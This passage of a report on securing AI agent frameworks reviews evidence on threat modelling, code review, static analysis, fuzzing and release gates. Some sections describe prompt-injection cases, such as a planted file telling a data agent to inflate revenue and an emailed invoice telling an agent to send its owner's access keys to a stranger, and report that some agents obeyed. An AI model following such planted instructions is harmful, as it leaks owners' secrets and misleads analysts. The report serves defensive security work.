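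The design lets the researchers compare frameworks that run the same model. With Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw failed 8% of the tests of lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others on a network), while Moonshot's own product, KimiClaw, failed 67%. In tests of fetching and setting up outside tools for an attack, OpenClaw failed 14% and KimiClaw failed 57%. Results also varied by model. OpenClaw never leaked data with GPT-5.4-Mini, but it did in 20% of the tests with Kimi K2.5.

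These differences rest on few tests. The smallest counts that fit the percentages are 1 failure in 12 against 8 in 12 for lateral movement, and 1 in 7 against 4 in 7 for outside tools. If those are the actual counts, chance is unlikely to explain the lateral-movement gap but could well explain the other. KimiClaw also differs from OpenClaw in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature made it less safe. Still, a large gap between two products running the same model is good evidence that security depends on the framework as well as the model.

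Agents that analyse company databases can fail without any flaw in their code. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 14 attack techniques on four open-source agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery. The attackers could only write requests or supply data. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst asks for total revenue after someone has planted a file with an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent has no rule on which source takes precedence, so it follows the file and reports an inflated figure. Each database query is valid, and the agent has permission to read everything it reads.

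### How much existing practice covers

Many of these flaws combine an old weakness with something that only a model does.

| Flaw | Conventional weakness | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph's saved states | SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation | Nothing |
| OpenClaw's sender checks | Identity based on a name that users can change | Nothing |
| Semantic Kernel's search filter | Code injection | Passes on the attacker's text |
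| Microsoft Agent Framework's saved sessions | Unsafe deserialisation | Takes in the text that later runs |
| Semantic Kernel's file copying | Unchecked file destination | Calls the function and picks the destination |
| OpenClaw's log headers | None | Follows data as if it were an instruction |
| The planted revenue file | None | Uses a false rule from an untrusted source |

The OpenClaw advisories allow a rough estimate of how common each combination is. The gateway, message channels, container boundary and operating system account for 282 advisories, or 60%. Most of these flaws would need fixing even if an ordinary script controlled the framework. Command policy, tool dispatch, and plugins and skills account for another 174, or 37%. The weaknesses there are mostly familiar, such as unchecked file paths, but the attacker's input often reaches them through the model's choices. The remaining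 14 advisories, or 3%, concern the model's context, the model provider or messages between agents. The estimate is rough because the cause of a flaw can't always be inferred from the component it affects. For example, some gateway flaws need a tool call, and some tool flaws don't.

By this estimate, established security practice has remedies for up to 97% of the advisories. Developers have known for decades to keep user input out of database commands, require a login by default, and check identity with something users can't change. These rules work for a framework once developers treat all model output as if an attacker had written it. Microsoft recommends this for any tool input the model can influence. Conventional code usually trusts values that come from inside the program, so developers following ordinary habits may not think to check the model's output.

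For the remaining 3%, developers can reduce the risk but not remove it. OpenClaw used to store a message from another agent as though the user had typed it. The fix labels such messages with their origin, which can lead the model to treat them differently but doesn't guarantee it.

The 97% is a share of advisories and does not measure harm. If developers fixed all 456 of those flaws, an agent with permission to read email and send files could still follow an instruction hidden in an email. The tests of running agents suggest that this remaining risk is large, at least for the systems tested, but it barely appears in the advisory counts.

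## Does threat modelling find the threats that matter?

Some of OpenClaw's flaws came from its design, such as the sender checks scattered across its messaging adapters. Teams use threat modelling to catch mistakes like these before anyone writes the code. In the published experiments, people found roughly one valid threat per hour, and student teams in one experiment missed about two-thirds of the applicable threats. None of these studies measured whether the finished software had fewer vulnerabilities. The usual procedure still works on most of an agent framework, but it can miss the main danger unless the team changes how it treats the language model.

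### How STRIDE works

*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) sums up the process in four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Microsoft's STRIDE method is a detailed way to answer the first two.

The team begins by drawing a data-flow diagram, which shows external entities (people and systems outside the software), processes (running code), data stores, and the data flows between them. The team also draws trust boundaries, which separate parts with different levels of privilege. In a payroll program, one boundary would run between an employee's browser and the company's server.

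The team then goes through the diagram looking for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE.

| Kind of threat | Example in a payroll program | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone logs in as another employee | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Someone alters the salary table | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation | A manager denies approving a bonus, and no record exists | External entities, processes |
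| Information disclosure | An employee reads a colleague's salary | Processes, stores, flows |
| Denial of service | The program crashes on payday | Processes, stores, flows |
| Elevation of privilege | An ordinary user gains an administrator's rights | Processes |

Even a small diagram, with two processes, a data store, an external entity and six data flows, has 35 combinations of element and threat for the team to check. Microsoft's handbook provides a tree of more specific threats for each one. To shorten the list, the team records its assumptions, for example that all connections are encrypted, and drops any threats those assumptions rule out. It ranks the remaining threats by likelihood and harm, then chooses countermeasures, such as logging every change to a salary.

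Lipner and Howard reported in 2005 that Microsoft's central security team considered threat modelling the highest-priority part of the SDL. They had figures on security bulletins, but said this ranking was based on anecdotes and the team's opinions. The team had seen the practice used on many products, so its judgement deserves some weight. But its members also ran the program, and they offered no comparison with products that had followed the rest of the SDL without threat modelling. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) reported that Microsoft had still not published any figures on how well STRIDE worked.

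### What student teams found and missed

Scandariato and colleagues tried to supply those figures. They asked 41 master's students, in ten teams, to apply STRIDE to a system for publishing digital newspapers. Each team spent about 25 hours in total, half of that on writing up the threats. Two of the researchers then checked the reports against the threats in Microsoft's handbook that applied to the system.

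The average team listed 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. About 81% of the threats teams listed were correct, but they found only 36% of the threats that applied. The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. In a third year, 16 more students analysed a version that already had logins and access controls, and found 31% of the threats.

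The 36% figure depends on how the researchers defined a missed threat. They counted any threat that was in the handbook but for which the team gave no example, so a trivial omission counted as much as a disastrous one, and threats outside the handbook were left out. Professionals might do better than students, but the students had several lectures on the subject, while most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training, according to a Microsoft account the researchers cite.

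The third year also gave some evidence that the exercise improves a design. Before using STRIDE, the four teams wrote requirements for logins and access rights but assumed that some form of login existed, even though the task explicitly included authentication. After using STRIDE, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. This result is more useful than a count of threats, because requirements can change what developers build. But the same students did the task twice, with no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the system for longer.

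### Does it matter which method a team uses?

STRIDE has two variants, in which analysts examine either each element of the diagram or each interaction between elements. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, randomly assigned 45 students to one of the variants, repeating an earlier experiment with 110 students. Neither experiment found a significant difference in productivity or in the share of threats that were correct. The results slightly favoured the element variant in the original and the interaction variant in the replication. The original did find a significant difference in the share of applicable threats that teams identified, but the replication did not measure this.

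Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, meaning that their shares of correct threats were within 5 percentage points of each other, but could not show equivalence. The test had little chance of doing so because results varied so much among the 22 teams that the standard error of the difference was about 12 points.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), a study at the truck maker Volvo, comes closest to testing whether people find the most important threats. Two teams of experts were given the design of a phone app that updates a vehicle's software. One team used STRIDE, in which analysts rank threats at the end. The other used eSTRIDE, in which analysts first identify the most important assets, then follow those through the diagram and skip threats to less important ones.

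The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13. But the eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the STRIDE team found. The STRIDE team listed another 15 threats without describing a realistic attack. For one of them it wrote only that "the phone can be hacked", whereas the eSTRIDE team explained how an attacker could collect the data. Both teams found only six of the 19 correct threats, so each team of experts missed about a third of the 19.

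The main weakness is that only one team used each method. The eSTRIDE team had four people and the STRIDE team three, so one good analyst could explain the gap. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues later studied two industrial cases in the journal version of *Finding security threats that matter*, and again the eSTRIDE participants found twice as many high-priority threats. This is the best available evidence for starting with the most valuable assets, but it comes from a handful of teams.

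The studies report productivity in different units, so the table converts it to correct threats per person-hour, including time spent writing them up.

| Study | Participants | Share of judged threats that were correct | Correct threats per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students | 81% | 0.9 |
| Original comparison of variants (element / interaction) | 110 students | 62% / 58% | About 1.0 / 0.7 |
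| Mbaka and Tuma (element / interaction) | 45 students | 40% / 43% | About 1.3 / 1.8 |
| Tuma and colleagues (STRIDE / eSTRIDE) | 7 experts | 100% / 100% | 1.0 / 0.7 |

The figures for the 110 students assume 4.5 people per team. Experts were no faster than students, and about one threat per hour is a useful rate for planning. The shares of correct threats are much less comparable, because Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if it lacked a proper description, while Tuma and colleagues put such threats in a separate category. Under the stricter rule, the share of correct threats for the STRIDE team at Volvo would drop from 100% to 44%.

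### Threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command

Few researchers have studied threat modelling in working organisations (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024, *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*). In one such study, *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of the 67 staff at the agency that defends the New York City government's networks.

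The participants used Center of Gravity, a method from military strategy, rather than STRIDE. An analyst identifies the asset that everything else depends on, works out what that asset needs to function, and asks how someone could take those things away. After an hour of training, each participant applied the method to their own job and produced a defence plan in 37 minutes on average.

The plans contained 147 measures. Participants said that 33% were new, 31% would improve existing defences and 36% were already in place. Two of the agency's leaders judged 16 of the 25 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately. A month later, 21 participants said they had implemented at least one of their measures.

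The researchers also examined the agency's logs for 120 days. Monitoring software that staff had installed on 1,331 more machines detected 541 intrusion attempts. A second login step stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. In a one-day trial, outside researchers invited to test a public web server found three previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the agency fixed.

These results are closer to real harm than a list of threats is, but they mostly show that monitoring, second login steps and outside testing work. At most, threat modelling persuaded the agency to adopt these measures, and without a comparison group, we can't tell whether it would have adopted them anyway. Participants volunteered, and asking them for an hour what worried them most might have produced much the same list. Stevens and colleagues reply that the agency already followed the relevant standards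 and still lacked these basic measures, which is a good reason to think some such exercise was needed.

The study measured plans, adopted defences and blocked attempts, but not whether the agency suffered fewer breaches. It also concerned network defence rather than software design. I therefore treat it as evidence that a short exercise can change what an organisation does, which is a necessary step towards reducing harm.

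### Language models as assistants

If each threat takes a person an hour, a language model that drafts the list could save a lot of work. Some trials test the easier task of sorting known threats into categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports that five models sorted threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE's categories, with a top accuracy of 72%. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the figure is a poor guide to current ability. Sorting is also the wrong skill to test, since the student teams' biggest failure was leaving threats off their lists. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tests models specialised for particular fields, but on the same sorting task.

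*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses a better design. The researchers took two applications with known, deliberate vulnerabilities, a cloud application and a banking application. They gave the architecture and data-flow diagrams to ThreMoLIA, a language-model assistant they had built, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. They then counted how many of the known vulnerabilities related to threats on each tool's list.

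This measure doesn't depend on an expert having thought of everything. But it has its own bias, because a vague entry such as "tampering with the database" can relate to many vulnerabilities without helping anyone find them. The comparison also can't settle which tool is better, because it covered only two applications and the developers of one of the tools ran the tests.

In practice, a language model is more likely to be used to advise a person than to replace one. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a pilot with 41 students and a plan to test whether such advice helps people judge if a proposed threat is real. A post on the Shostack + Friends blog argues that a model's list of threats should be compared with no threat modelling at all, or with the work of untrained people. That is the right comparison for a small project that would otherwise skip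 threat modelling. A team with a security specialist needs to know whether the model finds threats that the specialist missed.

### A threat model of an email agent

Suppose an agent reads its owner's email, sends messages and runs code. The external entities are the owner and anyone who emails the owner. The processes are the framework, the model and the code runner. The data stores are the mailbox, the agent's saved memory and the access keys for the owner's accounts. One trust boundary lies where email arrives from the internet, and another separates the code runner from the rest of the computer.

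A stranger can email an invoice with a hidden instruction to collect access keys and send them to the stranger. The agent reads the instruction when its owner asks for a summary of the morning's email. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found that some models obeyed similar instructions in an emailed report.

| STRIDE question | Threat it finds, and a countermeasure | What it can miss |
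|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone gives orders as the owner. Check the account's permanent ID. | The stranger doesn't pretend to be anyone else. |
| Tampering | Someone alters the saved memory. Restrict who can write to it. | The email arrives exactly as the stranger wrote it. |
| Repudiation | Nobody can tell what the agent did. Log every tool call. | The log shows that the agent sent the keys, but not which email caused it. |
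| Information disclosure | Someone intercepts the keys. Encrypt them. | The agent reads the keys and sends them through a channel it is allowed to use. |
| Denial of service | Code runs forever. Set a time limit. | Little, since the limit works whatever caused the problem. |
| Elevation of privilege | Code escapes its isolated environment. Strengthen the isolation. | The stranger uses the owner's permissions without breaking through any check. |

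The threats in the middle column are real, and the countermeasures work as they would in other software. The questions fail where they rely on the model to keep the owner's requests separate from the stranger's text. In the diagram, the email crosses a trust boundary. The model then combines it with the owner's request and produces a tool call, but the diagram doesn't show that the call may now reflect the stranger's wishes. Suwansathit and colleagues make the same point about OpenClaw, which has no basis for telling such a call from one the owner wanted.

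A careful analyst could still list this attack under elevation of privilege. But analysts discard threats that their assumptions rule out, and they could easily assume that the model does what its owner asks, which would rule out the most serious threat in the example.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, write that if an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can act on outside services, a prompt injection can bypass the rules on who may do what. The email agent meets all three conditions.

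The team can repair the procedure by giving the model's output the same trust as the least trusted text in its prompt. That puts a new trust boundary between the model and every tool. The team then asks, for each source of text and each action, what would happen if whoever wrote the text chose the action. Here the four sources are emails, attachments, saved memory and the output of code, and the three actions are sending a message, running code and writing to memory, which makes a manageable 12 questions.

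Likelihood is a poor basis for ranking these threats, because anyone who knows the owner's address can try the attack as often as they like. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), which adapts STRIDE to systems built on language models, gives token-wasting attacks a higher severity score when the attacker doesn't need high privileges. For the email agent, it makes more sense to rank threats by harm, as the eSTRIDE team did. Sending the keys to a stranger comes first. Writing to memory is also serious, since a false instruction saved there could affect later tasks.

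Two countermeasures would stop the theft even if the model followed the stranger's instructions. The framework could run code where it can reach neither the keys nor the internet, and it could require the owner's approval for messages to new addresses. Both make the agent less useful, since it couldn't download a software package or reply to a new customer on its own. They also wouldn't prevent some other harms, such as a false summary of the invoice. Preventing that would require a design that separates untrusted text from the agent's decisions.

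### MAESTRO and OWASP's agentic threat guides

Two organisations have published threat-modelling guidance specifically for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published MAESTRO in 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the environment in which agents interact. Analysts look for threats within each layer and for attacks that cross layers. OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*, from the same year, is closer to a checklist, with entries such as memory poisoning, tool misuse and manipulation of an agent's goals.

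Neither document reports an experiment in which teams using it found more threats than teams using STRIDE. The case for them is that they name dangers a conventional analysis can miss. OWASP's entry on tool misuse would prompt an analyst to consider the invoice attack. MAESTRO covers attacks that cross layers, which suits OpenClaw, where several moderate flaws combined into a serious one.

Scandariato and colleagues found that students missed the most threats in denial of service, which has one of the handbook's longest checklists. They thought the number of items had overwhelmed the students. Adding seven layers or another list could make this problem worse, especially if the team still has to go through STRIDE. The Volvo results suggest starting with the few actions that could do the most harm and tracing each one back to the text that could trigger it. The team could then use the guides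 to check for omissions.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by building an agent with known design flaws, as in the cloud and bank applications, and randomly assigning teams to use STRIDE, one of the newer guides or the 12-question approach above. Counting only the flaws that let an attacker cause serious harm would keep teams from scoring well just by listing more threats.

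## Which checks before release find the most flaws?

Threat modelling looks for mistakes in a design, but developers also make mistakes when they write the code. Before release, a team can look for these mainly through code review, static analysis, fuzzing and penetration testing. No experiment has compared all four. The two fullest comparisons cover static analysis and several kinds of penetration testing. In both, static analysis found by far the most flaws. But the techniques found almost entirely different flaws, and in the more recent comparison human testers found more of the serious ones.

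### Two comparisons on medical records software

Austin's 2011 thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, contains the data behind *One Technique Is Not Enough*, a paper by Austin and Williams. The thesis covers two web applications that store patients' records, OpenEMR and Tolven. A static analysis tool inspected the code, and an automated scanner sent attack inputs to each running application. Human testers also attacked each application, by exploring it freely or following a written plan of 137 tests. Austin then reviewed the two tools' warnings and removed the false alarms.

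| Technique | Real flaws in OpenEMR | Hours | Per hour | Real flaws in Tolven | Hours | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 1,321 | 40 | 33 | 50 | 18 | 2.8 |
| Automated scanner | 710 | 10 | 71 | 22 | 1 | 22 |
| Testers with a written plan | 63 | 67 | 0.9 | 37 | 67 | 0.6 |
| Testers exploring freely | 12 | 30 | 0.4 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The hours for the two tools are mostly the time people spent checking warnings. In both applications, a static analysis warning took about 28 seconds to check. The static analysis tool was 12 times as productive on OpenEMR as on Tolven because 26% of its OpenEMR warnings were real, compared with 2% for Tolven. The hours for the written plan include 60 spent writing it. Running it took about seven hours per application, so a team that reuses a plan spends far fewer hours than the table shows.

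The methods' findings hardly overlapped. Of the 1,371 flaws that static analysis found in the two applications, the scanner also found 5, the testers following a written plan found 6 and the testers exploring freely found 5. Static analysis missed every flaw in how the applications recorded users' actions, because a tool that looks for bad code can't easily detect missing logging code. A 2013 follow-up, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third records system and again found little overlap. It recommends using at least static analysis, which found the most coding errors, and testing with a written plan, which found the most design flaws.

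However, the totals depend heavily on how people count flaws. Static analysis reported 984 SQL injection flaws in OpenEMR, which runs all its database queries through one function that checks its input poorly. The scanner reported another 214, and Austin counted no flaw as found by both. If most of these flaws come from that one function, the two techniques overlapped more in causes than in locations. Repairing the function might also remove hundreds of reported flaws at once.

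Elder, Zahan and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a records system with almost four million lines of code, in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022). They merged warnings that pointed to the same flaw and rated each flaw's severity.

| Technique | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws no other technique found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 |
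| Testers exploring freely | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Testers with a written plan | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Automated scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 |

Together, the techniques found 329 of the more severe flaws. Free exploration, the best single technique, found half of them. Static analysis and free exploration together found at least 306, or 93%, because the other techniques found only one of the flaws that static analysis found. This is a good reason to combine a tool with human testers, though the 329 excludes flaws that every technique missed.

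Only about 2% of the static analysis warnings were false, compared with 74% and 98% in Austin's applications in 2011. The software and tools were different, but Elder and colleagues point out that official US tests of static analysis tools for Java showed a similar improvement. Human testers found flaws at least as fast as the automated tools, whereas Austin's scanner was far faster than any person. Part of that difference probably comes from how flaws were counted. The scanners' 787 correct warnings about OpenMRS represented 23 separate flaws, and Austin's 710 probably also represented fewer flaws than warnings.

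In the later study, students from a large security course did much of the free exploration, so many people attacked the same application. This gave free exploration an advantage that a company may not have. OpenMRS was also the only system tested, and a team with a different kind of product could easily see a different ranking.

### How many reviewers does it take?

Neither comparison included people reading the code. They also can't show what share of all flaws a technique misses, because nobody knew how many flaws the software contained. Experiments on software with known flaws can measure that share.

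*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a study published in 2013 in which 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the reviewers found all seven. Results varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

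A later experiment, reported in *Less is More* (2022), gives rates that a team can use for planning. In it, 150 volunteers, most of them professional developers, reviewed a 160-line change with two planted flaws. One flaw logged users' passwords whenever a database error occurred. The other protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to do either a plain review or one with instructions to look for security problems.

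If a share *p* of reviewers finds a flaw, the chance that *n* reviewers working separately all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last column of the table shows how many reviewers a team needs, by this formula, for a 90% chance that at least one finds the flaw.

| Flaw and instructions | Reviewers who found it | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logged passwords, plain review | 3% | 75 |
| Logged passwords, told to look for security problems | 46% | 4 |
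| MD5, plain review | 21% | 10 |
| MD5, told to look for security problems | 62% | 3 |

The estimate of 75 reviewers is very uncertain because it comes from one successful reviewer out of 33. That result can't rule out a true rate of 16%, at which 14 reviewers would be enough. Even so, asking people to look for security problems clearly helps far more than adding another reviewer or two. The paper says instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that is an odds ratio. The share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times.

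Some of the instructed reviewers also got a security checklist. It made no difference for the logged passwords, and the results for MD5 were 57% with a long checklist, 68% with a short one and 61% with the instruction alone. Giving the instruction takes almost no effort, so it is the obvious place to start. It may work less well in a real team, where people hear it every day and have a deadline.

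The calculation also assumes that a team picks its reviewers at random. Colleagues share training and habits, so they are likely to miss the same things, and a team would need more of them than the table suggests. Missing knowledge can also limit a review. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people a change that failed to check its input properly. After the first review, they told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again, but 60 people (41%) never found it. Reviewers did better when the flaw was a textbook SQL injection than when the program accepted a negative number it should have rejected.

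*A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, concerned security flaws. Reviews with more than two reviewers did better, which fits the calculation above. But the low share of comments doesn't prove that reviewers missed much, because most changes may have had no security flaw to discuss.

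### Static analysis and the flaws that became public

Elder's result that 98% of warnings were correct doesn't show how many flaws the tools missed. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) cites earlier tests in which individual tools for C missed 47% to 80% of known vulnerabilities and seven Java tools together missed 70.9%, and its own results are worse.

One study ran three widely used tools, CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep, on 20,000 versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects. Half the versions had a known vulnerability, and half came from just after a fix. The study counted warnings only in the files that the fix had changed. If a tool reacts to the vulnerability, the vulnerable versions should get more warnings than the fixed ones. Each score was how often a randomly chosen vulnerable version had more warnings than a randomly chosen fixed one, counting ties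 as half. A useless tool would score 0.5. The seven combinations of tool and release scored between 0.495 and 0.526.

Newer releases of CodeQL scored higher on F1, mainly because they flagged more versions, both vulnerable and not. F1 combines the share of vulnerable versions flagged with the share of flags that were right. It is a poor guide here, because a tool that flagged every version would score 0.67, while the best real tool scored 0.478.

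One example shows how a tool can seem to catch a flaw. CodeQL gave warnings on a vulnerable 2019 version of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, so the test counted this as a success. The warnings were in a different file from the one the developers repaired.

This is strong evidence that the tools rarely recognise the vulnerabilities that end up in public databases. It is weaker evidence about the flaws they catch earlier, because if a project fixes what a tool flags, only the flaws the tool missed can enter the dataset. Tang and colleagues also compared many different files, whose unrelated warnings could hide a small real effect. The result might also be better for Java.

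The two sets of results are consistent if static analysis tools find weaknesses that are real but mostly minor. In OpenMRS, 83% of the flaws these tools found were in the less severe group. A tool with few false alarms can still be worth running, as long as nobody treats an empty report as proof of safety.

There is also little evidence from tools in daily use. According to Kholoosi and colleagues, most research with practitioners offers guidelines and lessons, and fewer studies evaluate particular tools inside companies. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (2024) reports that most tests use artificial programs or whole vulnerable programs instead of the small changes that developers review.

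### Where fuzzing fits

Fuzzing is hard to rank against the other checks because neither medical records study used a conventional fuzzer. Automated scanners are the closest equivalent for web applications, since they also send generated inputs to running software. The best evidence for fuzzing itself is still Kaminsky's test of Microsoft Office.

A fuzzer needs a sign of failure, usually a crash, to detect a flaw. It therefore works well for memory errors in code that reads complicated files, but poorly for a program that shows one patient's record to another patient without crashing. Scanners have a similar limit. Elder and colleagues cite a 2010 test of 11 scanners in which the scanners found some types of vulnerability reliably and others not at all.

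OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, finds many bugs. The total mostly reflects how much code was fuzzed and for how long, so it can't be compared with the results of a week of code review. The length of a test matters even when researchers compare fuzzers. According to Elder and colleagues, a 2018 review of 32 fuzzing papers advised researchers to avoid arbitrary time limits and choose starting inputs carefully, which suggests that results depend a good deal on both.

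### What AI systems add

A language model can review code for security flaws without needing a rule for each kind. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared models with the free edition of Semgrep on four web plugins, each with a known vulnerability. The models found three of the four, though not on every attempt, and their detection rate was at most 63%. Semgrep found none of the four but reported 19 other issues. Four plugins are too few to establish a rate, and better rules might have helped Semgrep. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of a published flaw, which would make the test easier.

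That last problem doesn't arise when a check finds flaws that nobody knew about. *Argus* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents direct static analysis. The system found new vulnerabilities in popular open-source projects, and some have received CVE identifiers. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that researchers at the company AISLE used AI-assisted analysis to find 38 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, one of the two applications that Austin tested in 2011. These included SQL injection and flaws that let an attacker run code on the server. Serious flaws of a familiar kind were therefore still being found 15 years later in software that more than 100,000 healthcare providers use. The code had changed a great deal since 2011, so this doesn't show that the older techniques had missed these particular flaws.

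These counts of successes can't be compared with Austin's figures for flaws per hour without knowing how many reports were wrong, how long people spent checking them and what the computing cost. False alarms could easily matter more than computing. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each report from an AI system and a quarter of the reports are real, each real flaw takes an hour of checking. If one in 20 is real, it takes five hours. Austin's 28 seconds per warning is probably too low for AI reports, because many of Austin's warnings followed the same pattern and a person could dismiss them quickly.

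The older studies' ranking of techniques is therefore out of date, but their finding that different techniques expose different flaws probably still holds. AI has clearly changed how much people search for flaws, as the jump in Chrome's CVE count showed. No comparison like Elder's has yet tested an AI system and human testers on the same application and counted the flaws both found. Until one does, replacing the testers is risky, whereas adding an AI review requires little beyond the time to check its reports.

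### Checking the code of an agent framework

All of these checks work on the ordinary parts of an agent framework, such as OpenClaw's gateway and messaging adapters. Static analysis tools look for flaws like the SQL injection in LangGraph's search function.

The 13 advisories about sender checks are a better case for a written test plan. The code in each adapter worked as its developers intended, so static analysis tools had nothing odd to flag and fuzzers had no crash to detect. A tester could have changed an account's display name to that of a trusted person and sent the agent an order. A team could write that test once and repeat it on all 15 messaging platforms with little extra work.

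Fuzzing suits OpenClaw's command policy, which failed because the framework and the shell interpreted the same text differently. A fuzzer could generate thousands of odd commands, run each in an isolated environment and report a flaw whenever the shell did something the policy hadn't approved, rather than when a program crashed.

To find flaws that an attacker reaches through the model, static analysers need to treat the model's output as untrusted. Many of these tools use taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program to check whether it reaches a dangerous function, such as one that runs a shell command. They traditionally treat web requests and similar outside input as untrusted. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reviews several projects, including LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, which showed that model output can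 trigger the same kinds of flaw in agent frameworks and applications.

*Agent Audit* (2026) describes a tool built on this idea for Python code. It first finds functions that developers have given the model as tools, using 12 patterns from LangChain, CrewAI and other frameworks. It then marks function inputs and model output as untrusted and traces them to functions that run code, shell commands or database queries. A finding inside a tool gets a starting confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function, because the model, or anyone who can influence it, controls the tool's inputs.

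Semantic Kernel's hotel search inserted a city name supplied by the model into code and ran it. Agent Audit's method should give a tool like this a high score. But Agent Audit multiplies its confidence by 0.20 if it detects a check on the input, even one that tests only the value's type. A developer who confirms that the city is text would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.18, although an attacker's code is also text. Someone who reads only the high-scoring findings would then miss a flaw that is as dangerous as before.

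This analysis also works within one function at a time, so it can catch the hotel search flaw, where one function receives the input and runs it. It can't follow an attack through several components, like the combination of three flaws in OpenClaw. A human tester who understands the whole system has a better chance of finding that kind of attack.

Tracing data cannot find a flaw when the data never reaches a dangerous function. The planted revenue file, for example, led only to valid queries. Testers have to run the agent with its model and check what it does to find such flaws, and the result can change from one run to the next.

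## Does blocking a release on security tests work, and can it work for a model?

Finding a flaw before release helps only if someone fixes it. A security gate is a check that can block a code change or release until someone does. The best evidence on gates is about where developers see warnings. At Facebook, developers fixed over 70% of a tool's warnings when the warnings appeared during code review, and almost none when they came as a separate list. Those warnings were comments that didn't block changes, and there is no comparably good evidence on whether blocking adds anything. A team can also use a gate to test a model's behaviour, but a pass shows only that attacks probably succeed less often than a stated rate.

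### Gates on changes and gates on releases

A change gate runs on each proposed code change before it is merged into the main codebase. The developer still has the change fresh in mind, so a fix is usually quick. A release gate, such as the SDL's Final Security Review, examines the whole product shortly before customers get it. It can catch problems that no single change would reveal, such as a risky feature that has been on by default for years. But a serious finding may delay the product, which gives managers a reason to approve the release anyway.

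Lipner and Howard call the review "not simply a pass/fail exercise", because it should also show top management how well the software will withstand attack. A product team can add stricter conditions. For software that attackers target heavily, it might require that outsiders report no vulnerabilities in the new version for a set period before release. That condition is easy to check, but the result, like any count of reported flaws, depends on how hard outsiders are looking.

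Lipner and Howard report that the review had a significant effect on the default settings of Windows Server 2003. They were describing their own program, though, and the product had also been through a security push, so it is unknown how much the gate contributed to the fall in security bulletins.

Every gate needs a way to make exceptions. An unrelated warning in the same file shouldn't delay the fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A sound exception records who accepted the risk and why, and it expires on a fixed date so that the team has to review it. More than half of the companies in the BSIMM data don't handle exceptions this way.

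Developers can also get past a gate without asking, by relabelling a security bug as an ordinary one, marking a warning as a false alarm, or turning off the rule that produced it. Microsoft's reviewers re-examine relabelled bugs. False alarms make evasion more tempting. If each warning blocks a change and 20% of warnings are wrong, developers may start overriding the gate without reading the warnings.

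### Where Facebook put its warnings

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes what happened when the company moved warnings from Infer, one of its static analysis tools, into code review. At first, Infer ran once a night on the whole Android app. Its team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the fix rate was near zero. The team then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted the warnings as code review comments, and the fix rate rose to over 70%. The analysis and the rate of false alarms, which the team put at under 20%, stayed the same.

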